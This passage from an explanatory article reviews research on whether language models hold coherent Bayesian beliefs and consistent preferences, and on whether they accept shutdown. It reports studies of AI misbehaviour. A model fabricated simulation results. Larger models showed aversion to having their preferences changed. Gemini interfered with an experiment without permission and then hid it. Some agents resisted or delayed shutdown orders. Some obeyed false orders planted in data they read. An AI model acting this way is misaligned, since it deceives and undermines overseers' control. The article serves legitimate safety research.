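of the time. To get the lowest possible penalty, a model has to give "red" exactly this probability. It must therefore predict as if it had applied Bayes' rule, even if nobody told it about the urns.

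Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used a similar idea to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any further training. If a prompt lists "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo", a model will probably complete "Kenya:" with "Nairobi". In this theory the hidden task plays the part of the urn, and the model's prediction is a weighted average over possible tasks:

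P(next word | prompt) = Σ over tasks of P(next word | prompt, task) × P(task | prompt).

Each example shifts the weight towards the tasks it fits. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text and found that the networks learned from examples in this way. But the order of the examples also affected the networks' performance, whereas a Bayesian who treated the examples as independent draws would ignore order. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie and colleagues' account was the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning, and several others followed.

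The argument guarantees Bayesian answers only from a perfect predictor, and only on text like its training text. In 2024, Falck, Wang and Holmes tested real models for the martingale property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* When a model continues a sequence, the items it adds give it no new information about the world, so a Bayesian model's average prediction for a later item should equal its prediction for the next one. The researchers found violations of this property and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

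Their tasks were artificial, such as generating random numbers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeated the test with ordinary multiple-choice questions, asking a model the same question repeatedly while it could see its previous answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The martingale property requires the probabilities to settle, but settling doesn't prove that the property holds.

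The odd format may have caused some of the drift. On common-sense questions, the model's accuracy fell from 78% when it answered once to 50% when it answered repeatedly. Showing it five of its ordinary answers first brought accuracy back to 78% and greatly reduced the drift.

### How far do beliefs move?

A model can also be inconsistent in how strongly it reacts to evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured this with sentences such as "My favourite author is Jane Austen". They recorded how probable a model found "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as endings, before and after the speaker said "I prefer reading social observers". By Bayes' rule,

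log(new odds) − log(old odds) = log(probability that an Austen fan says this ÷ probability that a Shakespeare fan does).

If the model assigns the remark three times as high a probability when the speaker is an Austen fan, its odds on Austen should triple. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, over many such comparisons, between the change in odds that Bayes' rule requires and the actual change in the model's odds.

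Imran and colleagues tested models from five families, making 6,460 comparisons with each model. The coefficient was 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 and 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 about a hundred times larger. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.91. It also tended to be higher for models that did well on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

But the coefficient is a correlation, so a model that always changed its log-odds by half the correct amount would still get a perfect 1. Every model in the study reacted too weakly to evidence. When the evidence should have multiplied the odds by 10, the larger Qwen model typically multiplied them by about 3, and in about a quarter of comparisons it moved them in the wrong direction.

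These models were trained only to predict text, and the largest had about 15 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so the trend may not continue in larger models with further training. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters on evidence presented over several turns of conversation. Larger models again combined the evidence better, and their updates occasionally matched the exact posterior.

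### Reasoning that reinforces a first opinion

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and their opinions may change along the way. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether the direction of these changes was predictable. They fitted a straight line to many cases:

change in belief = M × initial belief + constant + error.

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. It should be zero on average for a Bayesian, whose initial belief can't be used to predict how that belief will change. If *M* is 0.1 and a model starts at 80% on one question and 30% on another, its first belief will typically rise by 5 percentage points more than its second. He et al. call a positive score "belief entrenchment".

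The study used forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o rated how strongly each model's reasoning favoured an answer at each step. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of six models, three types of question and three sets of instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for the Reddit opinions. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference overall.

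In forecasting, higher scores went with worse predictions, and at a score of 0.04, the typical forecast was worse than saying 50% every time. This suggests that positive scores aren't just a harmless result of models starting out too cautious. If they were, good reasoning would strengthen the models' first opinions, which should make their answers more accurate. Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings don't explain the positive scores either, because they push the score down. If GPT-4o rates an initial belief too high by chance, the belief will later seem to fall.

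He and colleagues studied models released in 2024 and 2025, including DeepSeek R1, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. But they didn't systematically study models trained this way.

### Consistent answers within one conversation

In October 2026 Filbry and colleagues questioned the common assumption that language models can't do Bayesian inference without help. They first looked for Dutch books in models' forecasts of political, economic and other events. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, a stricter condition should never be more probable than a looser one, and two wordings of the same question should get the same answer. They tested each requirement on ten scenarios.

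When each question was asked in a separate conversation, Dutch books were possible in over half the scenarios for nearly every combination of model and requirement. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave a higher probability that Russia would control at least 75% of the Donbass than that it would control at least 70%. When the questions were asked in sequence in a single conversation, Dutch books were possible in 10% of scenarios for Gemini and in one of the 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model from Google.

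This test treats a discrepancy of one percentage point the same as one of 23. The models' answers also vary somewhat at random, so chance alone would cause some failures across conversations. Passing is easier within one conversation, because the earlier answer is visible and a model that has just given 35% needs only subtraction to get 65%.

### Comparing models with an exact Bayesian

Filbry and colleagues then tested how well models combine evidence. In one environment, a model plays 20 Questions to identify an animal. After each answer, it rates how well each candidate fits all the answers so far. The researchers compare these ratings with a posterior they calculate from the model's own judgments about single questions.

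Suppose the answers to "Does it swim?" and "Is it bigger than a dog?" are both yes. If the model gives these answers probabilities of 1 and 0.2 for an otter, and 0.6 and 1 for a tiger, multiplying them gives 0.2 for the otter and 0.6 for the tiger. With equal priors, its posterior should therefore be 25% for the otter and 75% for the tiger. The test measures only whether the model's judgments are consistent with each other, so it doesn't matter here that the model might be wrong about tigers.

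In the other environment, ProteinWorld, the researchers can compare the model's beliefs with the correct posterior. Each world contains eight imaginary proteins with invented properties, and the model can choose among six experiments. The prompt gives the model the prior and every probability needed to calculate that posterior.

In a small example with four proteins, the correct posterior after one measurement was 96.7% for "Xylocorein" and 3.3% for "Nebulase". Without reasoning first, Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7%, which favours the right protein but by much too little. After reasoning, it gave exactly the correct figures.

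To measure such errors, Filbry and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ over hypotheses of (correct probability) × ln(correct probability ÷ model's probability).

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. In the example it is 0.967 × ln(0.967/0.643) + 0.033 × ln(0.033/0.357), or about 0.32, for the answer without reasoning. The measure is especially large when a model rules out a hypothesis too early, which is a serious mistake because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero.

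Without reasoning, all five models did badly in both environments, even in a version of ProteinWorld with simple formulas. The researchers also let an exact Bayesian choose its own questions or experiments. By the end, the average probability it gave the right answer was at least 30 percentage points higher than any model's.

Three of the models could also reason before answering, which improved their results considerably. In 20 Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In the simple ProteinWorld, it matched the exact Bayesian throughout. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic slips and answers cut short when a model ran out of space, not misunderstandings of Bayes' rule. The models also often used thousands of unnecessary words to recheck a correct answer.

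In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no simple formula gives the posterior, so an accurate answer requires a computer simulation. Filbry and colleagues report scores on this version only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It set up the problem correctly and recognised that it needed a simulation. But it had no way to run one, so it made up the results. (Gemma 4 31B noticed that it couldn't run code and made a rough calculation instead.) When Gemini could write and run code, its answers were nearly correct, as in this example:

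| Protein | Reference posterior | Gemini, reasoning only | Gemini, reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 27% |

Over the whole test, code brought both the divergence and the performance loss close to zero. When the researchers instead told Gemini not to simulate, it tried to simplify the problem and ruled out Luminase and Somatoplexin, which together had a 42% chance of being right.

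These results weaken the case for software that does the Bayesian calculations for a model. One such program, BED-LLM, uses the model only to estimate how likely a particular answer is for a particular candidate, and calculates everything else. Filbry and colleagues found that three reasoning models did about as well at 20 Questions when they handled the whole process themselves. The researchers still recommend keeping an explicit record of a model's beliefs, so that the beliefs stay consistent between conversations and people can inspect them.

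### Do stated beliefs guide decisions?

A model can calculate a posterior correctly when asked without holding one stable set of beliefs or using such calculations to decide what to do. Likewise, a doctor may solve a textbook problem about medical tests correctly and then ignore a test result in the clinic.

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes an instability that can remain hidden within a single conversation. The paper uses a version of 20 Questions in which the model secretly chooses a target and the user tries to guess it. A model might start with a horse in mind and end with a zebra. If no question had distinguished the two, checking the model's answers for contradictions would not reveal the change.

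In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities models state with the decisions they make. They gave a model facts about a patient and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same facts and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the patient's condition, the decision shouldn't improve a prediction of who is ill based on that probability. If a model gives a probability of 30% for each of a hundred patients, but the ones it diagnoses mostly do have the disease, its decisions must have used information that the 30% left out.

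This method avoids a problem with the two delivery robots, whose beliefs nobody could infer without knowing their goals. It works for a wide range of goals and allows for some randomness in decisions, but it can't rule out that a sophisticated model is deliberately misreporting.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of diagnosis. By one measure, the models' decisions contained information about the disease that their stated probabilities lacked in all 16 cases. The amount was small for the strongest models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced errors in predicting the disease by 5% on average for GPT-5 with more reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama.

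They also ran the same check as in the urn game, comparing a model's probability that a patient was ill with the weighted average of its probabilities given each possible value of another fact. The two typically differed by far more than they did for a standard statistical program, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this check. A model can therefore act on its stated beliefs even when those beliefs don't obey the axioms of probability.

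### Knowing more than they use

The gap between belief and action was much larger in games. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play games with hidden information, including a form of poker. In each round of the simplest game, a model and its opponent each chose between two actions, and the opponent chose each action with a fixed probability.

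The researchers used probes to estimate the models' beliefs from their internal activity. These internal beliefs were more accurate than the models' stated ones in four of five tasks. At first, the models updated their internal beliefs about the type of opponent roughly as Bayes' rule requires. But they reacted less and less to new moves, and by the tenth round the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient had fallen by more than half.

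The models also made poor use of their beliefs. Suppose an opponent plays heads 70% of the time and a model wins by matching it. The model should always play heads, which wins 70% of rounds. Playing heads only 70% of the time wins 58%. In the experiment, choosing the best action for the model's internal belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, this would have achieved 96% of the possible improvement. Acting on the models' stated beliefs would also have improved their play.

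When the researchers directly altered the models' internal beliefs, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials of this game, against 50% by chance. Writing the internal beliefs into the prompt influenced choices more strongly but didn't reliably increase winnings.

A probe is trained on the true answers, so it may find information that the model has no way of using. This is less of a concern for an opponent with fixed habits, because an accurate belief is then little more than a count of past moves, all of which were in the prompt. A more important limitation is that the prompt for this game required the models to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't write out their reasoning first. Since reasoning helped so much in Filbry and colleagues' tests, the gap may be smaller for models that can reason before they act.

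### Training models to be more Bayesian

If a model's beliefs drift predictably, developers can train it to reach the later belief immediately. Kim and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to give early answers that matched the probabilities they otherwise settled on later. This greatly reduced the drift, including on question sets not used in training.

The training did not always make the probabilities more trustworthy. On one set of science questions, the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy was 13 percentage points before training. Afterward, it was 8 points when the prompt included five sample answers, but 19 when it included only one. Stable beliefs can still be badly mistaken, as when a model is always 90% sure of the same wrong answer.

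Linlu Qiu and colleagues instead trained models to imitate an ideal Bayesian, including its mistakes. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a customer, then learns which one the customer preferred. Over five rounds, the assistant can infer how much the customer cares about price, duration, number of stops and departure time. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model on the customers' true choices.

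Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined what this training had changed. Gemma 2 9B, an older Google model, agreed with the ideal Bayesian's recommendation 84% of the time after learning from the ideal Bayesian, and 69% of the time after learning from the true choices. Before this training, it agreed little more often than the one in three expected by chance.

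A model that has learned to copy a Bayesian should agree with it more often, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also examined the models' internals. They inserted a different belief about the customer into each model and checked whether its recommendation changed exactly when it should. The model trained on the Bayesian's advice scored 77%, while the one trained on true choices scored 52%, close to chance.

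They also used a probe to read each model's beliefs, then calculated the best flight from those beliefs outside the model. For the Bayesian-trained model, the calculated choice matched the ideal Bayesian's 86% of the time, only 2 percentage points more often than the model's own recommendations did. For the other model, it matched 78% of the time, 9 points more often than that model's own recommendations. Training on the Bayesian's advice therefore improved both the model's beliefs and how well it used them, and most of the Bayesian-trained model's remaining errors seem to come from inaccurate beliefs.

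Tsvilodub and colleagues still conclude that the model is "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker", partly because changing its beliefs didn't always change its advice. They studied only the flight task, where the model had to learn about a few possible preferences and made the same kind of choice each time.

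## Do language models choose, and fail, like agents with one consistent goal?

An agent that maximises expected utility needs consistent preferences as well as consistent beliefs. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested whether language models have them. Most call what they measured "coherence", but they measured different things, and a system can have one kind without the others.

Suppose a translator compares ten charities. Her preferences are transitive if she never prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They generalise if improving a charity never makes her less likely to choose it. They motivate her if she translates better when her fee goes to a charity she ranks highly. Her errors are consistent if she makes the same mistake every time she translates the same sentence. A conscientious translator might have transitive preferences and still work equally hard for every charity,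 and then nobody could work out her ranking from her mistakes.

### Choosing between pairs of outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

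They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. In their formula, the utility of an outcome *x* varies randomly around an average μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] ),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a draw from the standard normal distribution (a bell curve) falls below *z*. If the averages are 1.5 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. No set of averages would fit choices that often went round in circles.

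The formula fitted larger models better. From a sample of sets of three outcomes, the researchers estimated that the largest models' preferences formed a circle less than 1% of the time, compared with a quarter of the time if a model tossed a coin for each pair. Larger models also came closer to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory when they compared lotteries. For example, the utility of an even chance of $100 or nothing was closer to the average of the utilities of $100 and nothing. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time.

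Developers surely didn't intend some of these preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, although the model may deny this if asked directly. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strong preferences had flipped. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show current models resist such changes.

When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" whichever order the options came in, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and they average the two orders so that it counts as 50–50. Their evidence is that averaging makes the utilities fit much better. But averaging would also cancel out a simple bias towards one letter, so the better fit doesn't show which explanation is right. A single forced choice also can't distinguish indifference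 from a preference gap. That would take a second question, like the one about the Fabergé egg with an extra dollar.

One result fits badly with the idea that models approach the ideal agent as they grow. When models chose between $1,000 now and other sums later, the value that larger models put on later money followed a hyperbolic curve more closely than smaller models' did, as people's choices also tend to. Under a simple hyperbolic rule, money *t* months away is worth 1/(1 + *t*) of its face value. An agent with this rule takes $100 today over $150 next month, which is worth only $75 to it. But it prefers $150 in 13 months (worth $10.71) to $100 in 12 months (worth $7.69). If it applies the same rule a year later, it will take the $100 instead, so a trader could charge it once to switch to the $150 and again to switch back. The test covered only delays from the present, so we don't know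 whether the models would reverse their choices in this way.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities. They had a large Llama model play six citizens for each question, using profiles from US census data, and trained a smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the citizens' votes. On new questions, the smaller model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open questions, it named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. This shows that developers can change how a model answers forced choices, but the effect on its other behaviour depends on whether that behaviour is related to those choices.

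A study of financial decisions found a similar mix of consistency and instability. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The models ranked investments almost perfectly consistently and rejected those that were worse on both measures. But how strongly a model favoured an option could change when the option was moved to a different place in the list, or when a third option was added that was clearly worse than one of the others.

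Such shifts matter most when a model is nearly indifferent. If its probability of choosing the safer investment falls from 95% to 85%, it still usually chooses the safer one, but if the probability falls from 52% to 42%, it usually chooses the riskier one instead. Buchanan and Foster required an answer in a single token (a word or fragment of a word), so the models had no chance to reason first. The researchers also trained an open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion.

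### Making an option better or worse

Fitting utilities to a fixed list of choices is fairly easy. In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model's preferences still make sense when one of the options improves. For each of 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues, they made a seven-step "ladder" with the original in the middle, three worse versions below and three better ones above. For example, a ladder could run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, people revised some of them, and GPT-5.5 checked that each step was a real improvement.

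The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. Each ladder and alternative therefore gave a series of seven win rates, and a model passed if the rate never fell as the option improved. Win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% would pass. If the fifth were 48% instead of 65%, the model would fail, because it chose the fifth version less often than the fourth. Each model produced 3,000 of these series. These are some of the pass rates:

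| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models a lot, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's. Larger models didn't reliably score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the standard GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which can't reason before answering, scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, may make preferences more orderly, but they didn't test this.

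The models could tell which versions were better, since they chose the better of two steps on the same ladder 97% of the time on average when comparing them directly. A model might therefore prefer an excellent generator to a good one, yet be less likely to choose the excellent one when each is compared with the same third outcome.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that circular preferences are rare. Three outcomes picked at random from a varied list of 500 will usually differ a lot in value, whereas neighbouring steps on a ladder are similar, and mistakes are more likely between similar options. A model can also fail the ladder test without having circular preferences. If an outcome's win rate falls from 90% to 85% from one step to the next, the model still usually chooses both versions over the alternative. The models did much better on less strict measures. A steadily rising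 curve fitted most series closely, and 77% of the series showed a statistically reliable trend.

The test is too easy in another respect, because a series that never changes also passes. If a model always chooses the alternative, all seven win rates are zero, so the rate never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average win rates hardly changed from one step to the next, and it showed fewer reliable trends than any other model. When the GPT-5.4 models reasoned, they passed more often but also showed fewer reliable trends. So some of the improvement may have come from models that settled on one option and ignored the changes to the other. That may be sensible, since no improvement to a generator has to outweigh a human life. But in those cases the test provides little evidence about whether the model's preferences generalise.

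Pass rates also varied widely by topic. With reasoning, they averaged 89% for outcomes about life and species, but 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. The researchers suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the text they learned from. This is plausible, but the religion figure is based on only one ladder and the personal-freedom figure on three.

### Working for a preferred outcome

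Even a perfectly ordered ranking of outcomes may have no influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work when success would lead to something they prefer. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to estimate the utilities that seven models assign to saving various people or animals and to enacting various policies. These utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

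Each model then did the same writing task twice. The tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

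Across 8,400 pairs, entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit.

Other changes to the prompt did improve the models' work. In one comparison, both prompts offered funding for a children's hospital, but one also stressed how important it was to perform well. Entries written with that added emphasis won 76.8% of the time. When the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", its entries won 61.2% of the time. So the judges could detect better work, and the models hadn't already been doing their best.

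Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the outcomes weren't attractive enough. A larger difference in utility didn't lead to a larger difference in quality, and the models produced no better work even for the prospect of saving 1,000 people than for a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays didn't help either.

But harmful consequences did lower quality. When the researchers offered to fund something plainly harmful, the entry won only 40.5% of comparisons with one written for no stated cause, even after they removed outright refusals. They chose the harmful causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, and did not measure each model's own preferences. So models don't simply ignore what their work will be used for. Perhaps training against harmful requests affects how models write, while a ranking of worthy causes does not.

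The experiment measured effort, but preferences might influence other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman describe earlier work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and pattern of refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A model may also doubt that any sponsor exists. The seven models tested included GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, but not the most capable models available at the time.

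Models' preferences can also differ between kinds of choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard one-off questions about sharing and the environment with their choices in strategic games. The one-off answers implied more concern for the other player's payoff and for the environment than the games did. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), much of the research on models' values treats each model as having one stable set, while other work tests whether those values stay the same when people ask about them differently. The results on effort and games are a good reason not to assume that a model's values are stable in this way.

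### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

A different way to look for a consistent goal is to examine how a model fails. If it is competently pursuing the wrong goal, it should tend to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore measured how much of a model's error comes from variation between repeated attempts at the same task. They divide the error into two parts,

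error = bias² + variance,

where the bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and the variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. The error incoherence is the variance divided by the error. For a set of questions, it is the total variance divided by the total error.

Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and a model answers A in 60% of attempts, B in 20% and C in 20%. One version of the measure gives a right answer an error of 0 and a wrong answer an error of 2: one point for leaving out A and one for choosing another letter. The average error is therefore 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The model's average answer is 0.6 of A, 0.2 of B and 0.2 of C, so the squared bias is

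(1 − 0.6)² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.24.

The other 0.56 is variance, so the error incoherence is 0.56/0.8, or 70%. A model that always answers B has a larger error of 2, but all of it is bias, so its error incoherence is zero.

The researchers gave models science and general-knowledge questions, bugs to fix in real software, and questions about safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their goals. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all available in the summer of 2025. For the main results on multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but other versions gave similar results.

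Their most robust finding is that the longer models reason or act, the less consistent their errors are. Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. So the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

Long reasoning may not itself make errors inconsistent. A model may reason for longer because it has already gone off in an unusual direction. When the researchers changed the models' settings to allow more reasoning, errors became slightly more consistent in every model except Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that length alone isn't the cause.

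Averaging several answers also helps, because it reduces the variance and leaves the bias unchanged. If the model in the example averaged four independent answers, its variance would fall from 0.56 to 0.14 and its error incoherence from 70% to 37%. Averaging is much harder for an agent that acts in the world, since it can't average an attempt in which it deleted a file with three in which it didn't.

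### Do larger models fail more consistently?

In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed level or fell with size, although this trend was noisy.

The clearest increase came from an artificial task, in which Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent. The researchers interpret this as evidence that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably. They also report an earlier survey in which people judged more intelligent animals, people, organisations and AI systems to be less coherent, but the survey measured only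 people's impressions.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the system to have. In an example from their blog post, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They don't regard such accidents as safe. They also still expect systems to pursue badly chosen goals that developers trained them to have, so they recommend more work on choosing those goals well.

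### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

Critics objected that error incoherence has little to do with how dangerous a system is. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay from February 2026, points out that the measure depends only on the proportions of bias and variance in a system's error. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 almost never goes wrong, but its error incoherence is above 99.9%. A rock, which always does the same thing, scores zero. By this measure, a superintelligence that completely dominated humanity could easily count as more incoherent than people.

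In the multiple-choice example, if a model gives the correct answer, A, 98% of the time and B the rest of the time, its average error is only 0.04, but its error incoherence is 98%. For a single question on which the model only ever gives one wrong answer, this version of the measure always equals the model's accuracy. Over many questions, the two can differ. A model that always gets 98 out of 100 questions right and always gives the same wrong answers to the other two is 98% accurate but has an error incoherence of zero.

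A commenter on the essay added that varied behaviour is sometimes optimal. In matching pennies, for example, a perfect player would look inconsistent to someone who compared its moves with a fixed target. Variety is also useful in creative writing.

The essay's author also disputes the findings on size. In another family of models, Gemma 3, larger models made more consistent errors on four of the five groups of questions and slightly less consistent errors on the hardest group. The small networks were biased on the artificial task because they couldn't do it, which is different from being able to do it and wanting something else.

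One of the paper's authors replied to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* and accepted some of its criticisms. The author agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. They listed two other kinds of coherence that the paper hadn't studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether its errors within a single attempt are related. They also agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper and blog post use "error incoherence", and the blog post now describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

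Another commenter defended the paper, arguing that if training produced a powerful planner with the wrong goal, its failures should usually be consistent, because it would pursue that goal competently. In one well-known experiment, for example, an agent had learned to run to the right-hand end of a video game level instead of collecting the coin. Inconsistent failures would therefore be some evidence against this kind of danger. The essayist replied that a deceptive system could behave well during the measurements, and then its ordinary mistakes would reveal nothing about its real goal.

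The choice of tasks limits the evidence even for models that aren't deceptive. Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with clear targets, and they believe developers had trained the models towards much the same targets. A model trained to answer science questions correctly is unlikely to pursue a different goal while it answers them. These tasks are therefore useful for studying unreliable work, but they would rarely reveal a goal that conflicts with what people want.

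Other situations can produce much more consistent failures. In the workplace tests by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with an experiment without permission in 19 of 20 runs. If the right behaviour was to leave the experiment alone, the simple measure from the multiple-choice example gives an error incoherence of 5%. Gemini was much less consistent about hiding what it had done, which it did in 11 of the 20 runs, giving an error incoherence of 45%. Lynch and colleagues had looked for a scenario that would produce failures, but their results still show that a model can reliably act against its user's wishes in one situation, even if most of its mistakes elsewhere are inconsistent.

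## Can the theory help people to keep AI under control?

Developers who want a correctable AI can choose which properties of the ideal agent to keep. They might build an agent that maximises expected utility but is unsure what people want, an agent with deliberate gaps in its preferences, or a system that makes predictions without having any goal. Researchers have proved theorems about mathematical models of all these designs, but it is often harder to establish whether a trained system would fit any of the models.

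### Do current models stop when people tell them to?

Today's AI agents usually stop when an operator orders them to, but not always. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took records of agents at work, cut each one off partway through, added an order to stop, and recorded what a model did next. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply in 0.8% of those with software bugs, 3.6% of those with command-line tasks and 1.4% of those with real developers' sessions. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

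Some models carried on even after confirming the signature. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a shutdown order but asked for a delay because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it.

The signature made a large difference. In a smaller set of command-line tests without it, Claude Fable 5 failed to comply 23% of the time, compared with 0% when it could check for a signature, and Qwen failed 47.5% of the time. Carrying on isn't always wrong, because an unsigned order might come from an attacker. When the researchers hid false orders in data that the models read while working, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one. Whether a model stops therefore depends partly on what it takes the order to mean. This is also the central idea of the best-known theoretical proposal.

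### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever a certain person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan immediately and bypass the person, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the plan and wait for the person to either allow the plan or switch the robot off.

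Suppose a robot assigns probability 0.6 to its plan being worth +10 to a person and probability 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who judges correctly will allow the plan only if it is good, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore leaves its off switch alone, even without a rule against disabling it.

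With a person who never makes mistakes, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is the smaller of two numbers:

- the probability that the plan is good × the average gain if it is;
- the probability that the plan is bad × the average loss if it is.

In the example these are 6 and 8, so the advantage is 6. Neither number can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The person's decision is useful to the robot because it provides information that can change what happens next, which is also why seeing the ball was worth 40 cents in the urn game.

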